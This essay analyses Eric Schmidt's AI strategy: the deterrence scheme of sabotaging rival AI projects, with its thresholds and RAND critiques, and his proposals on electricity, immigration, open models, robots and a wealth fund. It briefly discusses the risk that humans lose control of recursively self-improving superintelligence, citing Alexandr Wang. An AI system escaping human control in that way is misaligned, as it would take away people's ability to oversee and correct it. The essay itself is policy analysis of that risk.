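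Deterrence would weaken if self-improvement took more years to begin, because A could use the time to disperse or bury its computers and develop training methods that need less hardware in one place. Schmidt and his co-authors therefore propose that states agree to keep their AI concentrated and vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that without such an agreement, once projects can withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and be dangerously unstable. A very fast recursion would have a similar effect, because planting an insider or spoiling a training run takes preparation. If B discovered the project with three weeks left, it would have to start near the top of the escalation ladder.

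### Would anyone really attack?

Even if B could succeed, it would have to prefer an attack to the risk of waiting. Let p be the chance, in B's judgement, that A's project will end in A's dominance or in disaster. Let L be the loss to B if that happens, q the chance that an attack prevents it, and C the cost of attacking, including retaliation. Attacking makes sense for B if

p · q · L > C

Suppose L is 100 and C is 20, in arbitrary units. If B's method of attack works 80 per cent of the time, B would attack once it thought the danger was more than 25 per cent likely. If the method works 25 per cent of the time, B would have to think the danger was more than 80 per cent likely. Doubts about sabotage therefore make doubts about detection a greater obstacle to attacking, and vice versa.

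B could lose far more by attacking. Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If C rises to 60, B needs to be 75 per cent sure even with the better method. B's public would also have to accept the attack, although most people regard training an AI model as ordinary business and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments understand the danger. They see a bid for total dominance as aggression and sabotage as self-defence.

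A slower recursion is easier to detect but gives B less reason to attack. If progress is gradual, B can copy or steal what A does, so it loses little by waiting. If progress is very fast, B has strong reason to attack but may not find out in time. MAIM works best in between, when a recursion is fast enough to frighten B and slow enough for B to see and stop it, but nobody knows whether a real recursion would fall in that range.

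A's choice matters as well. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, in an earlier critique for RAND, argued that the threat might not deter A at all, because giving up the project voluntarily costs A about as much as losing it to sabotage. If winning is worth G to A, if B's sabotage costs it an extra K, and if m is the chance that B succeeds, then A should hold back only when

m > G / (G + K)

With G at 100 and K at 10, B's attacks have to work more than 91 per cent of the time. B could lower that threshold to 50 per cent by threatening damage worth 100, but that means punishing the whole country rather than just stopping the project. Abecassis expects MAIM to drift toward such threats, which would make it much more dangerous.

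Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a government facing steadily rising pressure wouldn't pursue superintelligence at all costs. They also think threats can steer it towards less risky methods, since a rival would attack a project attempting recursive self-improvement but tolerate ordinary AI development. This seems right for a cautious government, but less convincing for one that believes its rival is about to win.

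### A poor copy of MAD

Under MAD, neither nuclear power gains by striking first, because the other could absorb the attack and still destroy the attacker. MAIM relies on prevention, so it rewards the state that strikes early enough. Mazarr thinks this reverses the logic that kept the Cold War from becoming a direct war. He, Rehman and Mueller predicted that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", leading to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state that won the race before anyone attacked it might also be able to block an attack, which gives both sides another reason to hurry.

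Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference. They call the parallel with MAD a teaching device and instead compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons. They say sabotage prevents the project directly, so it needs no secure second strike and works even if A doesn't know who did it. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States do, so the comparison leaves out the most frightening risk, nuclear retaliation.

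Their better reply is that the danger of war comes from the race itself. Poor intelligence, sudden breakthroughs and the temptation to strike first would exist even if nobody had written *Superintelligence Strategy*, and rules for escalation should make them less deadly. The critics need to show that MAIM makes these dangers worse. Mazarr's best evidence is that, as of early 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed to think in MAIM's terms. American officials assumed they were ahead, and Chinese experts, by most accounts, saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Teaching both governments to see each other's data centres as targets could create the fear that MAIM is supposed to manage.

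### What RAND would do instead

RAND's 2026 work has shifted from threats to resilience. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI. Each would also invest enough to keep up, improve its intelligence gathering and protect its own systems. He would disperse, hide and defend data centres, the opposite of what MAIM requires. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise want America to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims neither to win the AI race nor to restrict its pace.

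By September, RAND had published a longer plan called "Freedom of Action". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises it as spending money now to keep options open, because nobody can tell which path AI will take. The plan includes technology to verify future agreements and "break-glass plans" for crises, so it would leave MAIM's more cooperative measures available.

Resilience would leave both countries safer from a mistaken attack, but it is weakest in the case Schmidt worries about most. If recursive self-improvement gave one country a decisive lead within months, two well-defended rivals would have no way to stop each other, and a promise of restraint would do little for the one that was losing. Mazarr answers that such a leap is unlikely. Schmidt and his co-authors think the danger is too great to rely on that.

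### What Schmidt and Wang have said since

In April 2025, Schmidt acted out the two-state case in a conversation at the TED conference. He said a rival six months behind might steal the leader's code or sabotage its work, and might bomb the data centre if neither was possible. He added that people were already discussing such scenarios with nuclear-armed opponents in mind.

His remarks at the Abundance Summit in March 2026 are hard to reconcile with the paper. MAIM relies on one government being able to stop another's most advanced project, but Schmidt thinks no single government can stop AI. He also described, without alarm, a company with a million AI researchers, which would be a larger version of the fleet Hendrycks gives as an example of what a rival should be ready to sabotage. Schmidt could say that America should lead in ordinary AI and stop short of recursive self-improvement, but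 he would then have to favour a limit on American laboratories, the kind of slowdown he said he wasn't suggesting.

Wang's position changed more visibly. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI and put him in charge of Meta's AI work. On 22 November 2026, after a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude, Wang published an essay on X saying that "superintelligence is arriving". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, quotes him as saying that the models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, and that the remaining obstacles were specialist know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation.

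He also wrote that building an atomic bomb was "a homework problem" next to the Riemann hypothesis. That may be a fair comparison of intellectual difficulty, but most of the Manhattan Project's money went on factories to make uranium and plutonium, and no proof could have replaced them. The remark supports both the authors' view that AI could soon outthink weapons scientists and Mazarr's view that a decisive weapon would still take time to build.

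In *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, Giella (2026) reports that Wang found it hard to imagine humanity staying in control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or of a superintelligence 1,000 times as capable as people in every field. He criticised the industry for treating superintelligence as inevitable and rejected any "handover" of society to AI. After a backlash, he pointed to Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model and to Mark Zuckerberg's call for most computing power to serve customers instead of improving AI. Wang was an executive at Meta, which expected to spend at least $135 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure.

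If Wang is right about control, the two-state case changes. The 2025 paper allowed that the winner might keep control and dominate everyone else, and that possibility would tempt A to run the risk. A government that thought it would almost certainly lose control would have no reason to race, and would hold back even without the threat of missiles. Deterrence would still matter for a government that believed it could succeed where others would fail.

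## What does Schmidt want governments to do at home?

Schmidt wants the American government to remove obstacles to a much larger electricity supply, admit more skilled immigrants, pay for open-weight models and keep chatbots from harming children. He also wants the country to compete with China in robots, and universities to teach every new student to use AI. Most of this would take years to have much effect, so it would help a country that reached superintelligence in 2040 much more than one that got there by 2029. The programme therefore fits Schmidt's doubts about the San Francisco consensus better than it fits the consensus itself.

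### The 92 gigawatts

Schmidt's main request is for more electricity. He made it to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 9 April 2025, probably in the same week as his talk on the consensus. According to the official record, *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025), he thought data centres would most likely need 29 more gigawatts by 2027 and another 67 by 2030, or 96 in all. In the record he also says that the industry's share of American power could rise from 3 to 99 per cent, which must be a slip or a transcriber's error. By July his figure was 92 gigawatts, as Smith reports in *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail* (2025), and he repeated it at the Abundance Summit in March 2026.

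A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Schmidt got about 60 nuclear plants by assuming 1.5 gigawatts each. In 2025 he had assumed one gigawatt each, which would mean 92 plants. All the reactors now running in the United States produce about 97 gigawatts, so he was describing nearly a second U.S. nuclear fleet within five years.

He has used the number for two different things. In 2025 it was the extra power that data centres would need, and in March 2026 he called it a shortage. A shortage is only what remains after counting new supply:

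shortage = growth in demand − growth in supply

If demand grows by 92 gigawatts and power companies add 80 that data centres can use, the country is short by 12.

Schmidt's figure has held up well as a forecast of demand, since it falls between the increases implied by two 2026 forecasts. S&P Global (2026) puts the grid power going to American data centres at 64 gigawatts in 2025 and forecasts 183 for 2030, an increase of 119. *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026), from the research firm BloombergNEF, forecasts a total of 118 gigawatts in 2030. That would be an increase of only 54 from S&P's starting point, though the two firms may not count the same things.

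Both firms have raised their forecasts by more than half within a year, so neither forecast is very reliable. BloombergNEF raised its forecast mainly because developers had announced another 101 gigawatts of projects since December, but developers don't build everything they announce. Walton (2026), in *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*, reports that a different BloombergNEF model, based on chips, reaches 207 gigawatts by 2033, which is more than the firm's main forecast for 2035.

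Other researchers estimate the electricity that data centres will actually use, which is less than their full capacity. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, expect 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, or 11.8 per cent of the national total. That is an average of 74 gigawatts, with a range of 59 to 96. EPRI, the power industry's research institute, expects a share of 9 to 17 per cent, up from 4 or 5 today (*Powering Intelligence 2026*, 2026). Schmidt's own estimate in March, 10 per cent, was if anything cautious.

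The shortage is probably much smaller than 92 gigawatts. The consulting firm ICF expects 445 gigawatts of new capacity by 2030 (Howland, *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030*, 2026). Most of it is solar panels, which produce about a quarter of their rated output over a year, and batteries, which only store power, so one can't simply subtract it from demand that runs day and night. But orders for gas turbines, which can run day and night, reached 51 gigawatts in 2025 after years at or below 11, according to S&P Global.

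BloombergNEF has come closest to estimating the shortage itself. It forecasts a gap of 19 gigawatts in 2035 even if companies connect new supply at a record pace every year until then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*.

Some regions will run short sooner. ICF expects no spare capacity after 2027 in Texas or in PJM, the grid that serves 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM's auction for 2028–29 supply fell 6.8 gigawatts short of what reliability requires, according to EconoTimes' *EIA Sees U.S. Electric-Power-Sector Generation Near 4,390 Billion Kilowatthours in 2026* (2026). Still, the body that oversees grid reliability judged in November that the supply outlook for this winter had improved, according to Skinner's *New Data Centers Will Add Pressure to US Power Grid This Winter* (2026).

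Arshad (2026), in *A 'mismatch in timing'*, reports a more alarming comparison, in which data-centre demand grows by 19 per cent a year and the grid by 2 per cent. But data centres use only about 5.9 per cent of American electricity, so their growth would add about 1.1 per cent to total demand in the first year. A grid growing by 2 per cent can cover this if other demand stays flat. If both rates continued, the yearly increase in data-centre demand alone would exceed the grid's growth in about four years, so Schmidt is right that the problem is coming.

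Schmidt's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt covers chips, software and buildings. At that rate, 92 gigawatts would cost $4.6 trillion, which he expects private investors to provide. A gas plant costs a small fraction of the price of the equipment it would power, so AI companies can afford to pay far more for electricity than households can. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, said at the hearing that consumers must not pay for infrastructure that private companies need.

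### What new power could do by 2029

Schmidt asked Congress for "energy in all forms" and for an override of the rules that slow transmission lines, which he said take 18 years on average. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, each took about a decade to build. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), he wrote that he wants Washington to make fusion a national priority, but he told the members that fusion would not arrive soon enough.

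None of these projects would be finished by spring 2029, the later end of the forecast Schmidt attributed to San Francisco in March 2026. Gas turbines, solar farms and batteries could help by then, and he thought the new power would probably come from natural gas and renewables. Arshad reports that technology companies are already turning to their own gas plants.

It is also unclear that the self-improvement the consensus predicts would require 92 gigawatts. The million AI researchers in Schmidt's illustration would draw about two gigawatts if each used one chip continuously. A laboratory would want much more for training and experiments, and a shortage could delay its work. But much of the new power would serve people who use AI at work and at home, and they would need it even without superintelligence. The case for building it depends on high demand for ordinary AI, which already exists.

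Schmidt's argument on climate change depends on how soon AI advances. He told the committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, that the problem was real but that the country couldn't give up any source of energy now, because AI would help to discover new materials and cleaner sources. A gas plant built in 2027 may run for thirty years or more. If AI makes those discoveries by 2030, the extra emissions may be justified, but if it takes until 2045, the plant will have done most of its damage.

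David Turk, a deputy energy secretary under President Biden, offered the committee a less speculative plan. He wanted Congress to keep the tax credits for clean power, since renewables and storage would make up 93 per cent of the capacity added in America in 2025. Congress cut back the credits for wind and solar that July. Schmidt has praised the Trump administration for speeding up permits, but anyone who wants every form of energy soon should object to the cuts.

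### People and skills

In March 2026 Schmidt called for "lots of immigrants", especially highly skilled ones, saying America needs the smartest people in the world to build AI systems. As another reason, he told CEPA, a think tank on relations between Europe and America, that he thought China would have money and markets but would lack access to talent, since people would rather live and work in a democracy.

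This proposal could work quickly, because a government could issue a foreign mathematician a visa in months and she could contribute to research before 2029. Changing the law is much slower, and Congress last overhauled legal immigration in 1990. The administration has moved in the other direction, putting a $100,000 fee in September 2025 on many new applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers.

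Under the San Francisco consensus, the value of immigration reform depends on how soon AI can replace researchers. A brilliant researcher would be extremely useful until AI could do her job, and then a company could run a million AI substitutes. If that happened in 2028, a reform passed in 2027 would have achieved little, but if AI keeps needing people to choose the research questions, as Schmidt's own doubts suggest, the same reform would be useful for decades.

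Schmidt's education proposal was mainly for universities, though state governments run many of them. He told the Abundance Summit that universities should "stop everything else" and design a first-year course in prompt engineering, the skill of giving AI systems good instructions. He wanted it to start that September for every student, in the arts as well as the sciences, because they would express themselves through AI in music, art and writing. He said universities were "completely opposed". Diamandis thought the course should begin in high school.

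A student who took the course in September 2026 would graduate in 2030. San Francisco's forecast puts the superintelligence moment near the end of her second or third year. If that forecast is right, the course would prepare her for a working life that barely resembles the one she had planned. The course makes more sense if AI remains a tool for many years, although prompting tricks will quickly become outdated as models get better at understanding ordinary requests. The ability to judge AI's answers would stay useful for longer.

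### Open models and robots

At Harvard in December 2025, Schmidt called for the government and non-profits to put more money into open-source AI with "American values and human values", according to The Harvard Crimson. He thought Chinese companies led in models that anyone can download, and expected other countries to adopt those faster than closed American ones. In his written testimony he had accepted that China might exploit open Western models, but thought that closing everything would slow the West down more.

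Beijing may soon weaken part of this argument. Hsu (2026) reports in *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic* that Chinese officials have been talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about limiting overseas access to their models. If officials impose the limits, China's free models will threaten American influence less, but foreign users will need a replacement, and an American one would have a better chance of being adopted than it has now.

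Schmidt's proposal that governments fund open models is hard to defend if his short timelines are right. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so his last resort of unplugging a dangerous system would be useless. In his 2025 paper on deterrence, he also asked governments to protect model weights from theft, which conflicts with releasing them openly. He could resolve the conflict by funding only models well behind the frontier. But if AI progress is about to speed up sharply, a model that is a year behind may still be able to help strangers build a pathogen or automate AI research. If progress is slow, governments would have more time to test each model before its release.

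Schmidt is gloomier about robots. He told the Abundance Summit that China would probably win the market for cheap ones, because its electric-car industry already makes the same kinds of motors and systems. He called letting China dominate electric cars an error, and he didn't want America to lose robotics the same way. He wants America to build huge, integrated factories like China's, and he thinks the contest for expensive and industrial robots is still open. He offered little detail about what the government should do.

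Factories take years to plan and build, so a robotics policy would change little by 2029. But factories would matter even more if the consensus were right, because a superintelligence in a data centre could design a better battery or medicine, but someone would still have to make it. The country with more robots and factories could profit from the invention first, even if another country's AI had designed it.

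### Which race does he want to win?

In April 2025 Schmidt told Congress it was "crucial that America get there first". He was more worried about China reaching superintelligence than about Taiwan, because it would change the global balance of power in ways nobody could predict.

Four months later, Schmidt sounded much less sure that superhuman AI was achievable. Programmable Mutter quotes an article he wrote for the *New York Times* in August 2025 with Selina Xu, who researches China and technology at his family office. They wrote that nobody knew how soon AGI would come, and that science had "yet to find a clear path to building intelligence that surpasses humans". They worried that Silicon Valley's fixation on this goal was alienating the public and distracting the country from useful things existing AI could do. They argued that China cared less about surpassing humans and more about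 using the technology it had.

Henry Farrell, the political scientist who writes Programmable Mutter, thinks this undermines a strategy that Schmidt did more than anyone else to shape. The strategy assumed that competition with China matters above all, that AGI is close, that whoever builds it first will probably win, and that American control of advanced chips can hold China back. Farrell suspects that it depended on the hope of a self-improving system, because a permanent lead would have justified angering China and losing exports. If that hope is mistaken, he argues, much of the strategy has no basis.

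Schmidt tried to combine the two positions in December 2025, in a short essay for *TIME* called *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race*. He wrote that several contests are under way at once, including one for AGI and one for everyday use. He cited a poll in which 60 per cent of Chinese employees used AI at least weekly, against 37 per cent of Americans, and a Chinese plan that aims for 90 per cent integration of AI across key sectors by 2030. His greatest fear was "winning the AI frontier and still losing the AI era". He wanted American companies to train their workers and give smaller firms access to powerful models.

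The essay is consistent as a hedge. A country that doesn't know whether superintelligence is three or thirty years away should prepare for both, and most of Schmidt's programme would help in either case. The essay is harder to reconcile with his remark in March 2026 that America should do "whatever it takes" to win. If a short lead in self-improving AI could become permanent, as his deterrence paper assumes, the share of Chinese office workers using chatbots would hardly matter. America has little reason to take large risks to be first if everyday use decides the outcome. Building self-improving AI first and spreading everyday use also compete for the same chips, electricity and engineers, and the essay doesn't explain how to divide them.

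Schmidt may also be wrong about China's priorities. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agrees with him that America concentrates too heavily on language models, but finds that China is still pursuing AGI. The Chinese government supports several routes at once, including brain-inspired systems and AI that learns from the physical world through machines such as robots. Some leading Chinese scientists think learning from the physical world is the most likely route to an early form of AGI. The cheap robots that Schmidt treats as a separate contest could therefore be part of China's attempt to build AGI.

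Schmidt's tone towards China has softened since 2020, when he was warning of its "high-tech authoritarianism", as Vanian reported that September. In March 2026 he insisted that China was a competitor and "not enemy". His written testimony also called for talks with Beijing on shared dangers such as AI-assisted bioterrorism. He blamed part of America's weakness on poor organisation and wanted a small technology council in the White House, ideally under the vice-president, which the commission he chaired had proposed in 2021. A president could create the council in a day, so it is one of the few items on the list that could be done within a three-year deadline. Four years after the proposal, it still did not exist.

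### Children, workers and profits

Schmidt asked Congress for "light touch" regulation of AI's cyber and biological threats. He is stricter about children. He told the Abundance Summit that the country had to think about age limits and that the deaths of teenagers who had used chatbots needed attention "right now". The case for acting on this would be as strong if today's models never improved. The main difficulty is that a company can't keep children out without checking everyone's age.

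By July 2026 he had gone much further. After a trip to China, he and Xu wrote another *New York Times* essay, quoted in Chief Organizer's *A Tech Turncoat on AI Boom* (2026). They called for a "populist AI agenda" that treats AI as a public project, as NASA did with space. They suggested giving citizens some of the profits, perhaps through a sovereign wealth fund (a state investment fund) like Norway's. They also praised China's restrictions on AI, such as a ban on AI companions for minors and court rulings that employers may not dismiss workers just to replace them with AI.

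The essay cites a Gallup survey in which 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to regulate AI even if that slowed progress, according to the Santa Barbara Independent. In March Schmidt had said he wasn't suggesting slowing anything down. He can support regulation without suggesting a slowdown if he thinks the rules he wants would slow progress only slightly, but most of the adults surveyed would accept a slowdown.

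A wealth fund is the proposal that follows most directly from short timelines. If AI soon does most paid work, income will move from wages to the owners of AI companies, and people without shares will need another way to receive some of it. Governments would have to set up the fund before then, while the companies were still cheap enough to buy into and too weak to refuse. Norway created its fund in 1990 and made the first deposit in 1996. On a similar schedule, an American fund agreed in 2027 would receive its first money in 2033, later than every date for superintelligence that Schmidt has reported from San Francisco. Chief Organizer, a community organiser's blog, welcomed the idea but said it had no chance of being adopted by either the government or the companies.

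### His own money

Schmidt would gain from much of what he recommends. Faster permits would help the data-centre company he started with friends. In written testimony to Congress, he asked for federal support for fusion, and he told Congress the same day that he was investing in it. Public money for open models could go to Reflection AI, which he has backed. In the same testimony, which was for a hearing on energy, he called for significant federal investment in space, a month after he took over a rocket company.

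Critics extend this complaint to the race itself. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the 2021 commission as "stacked with industry insiders" and lists its warnings about China among the steps that led Washington to adopt the industry's view. An industry can expect subsidies and lighter rules if it persuades the government that there is a race.

Schmidt has been open about several of these interests, but that doesn't remove the conflicts. A better defence of his advice is that others without his portfolio reach similar conclusions. Professional power forecasters now expect about as much demand as he did. Turk, who served under a Democratic president and disagreed with the Republicans about tax credits, also called having as many AI data centres as possible in America an economic and national security imperative. Schmidt's request on space deserves more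 suspicion because nobody has given it comparable outside support.

The wealth fund proposal is the best evidence that Schmidt isn't simply arguing for his own profit, because a fund paid for by a tax on AI companies would reduce the value of his stake in Anthropic. He would lose much less, and might gain, if the government instead bought the fund's shares at the market price.
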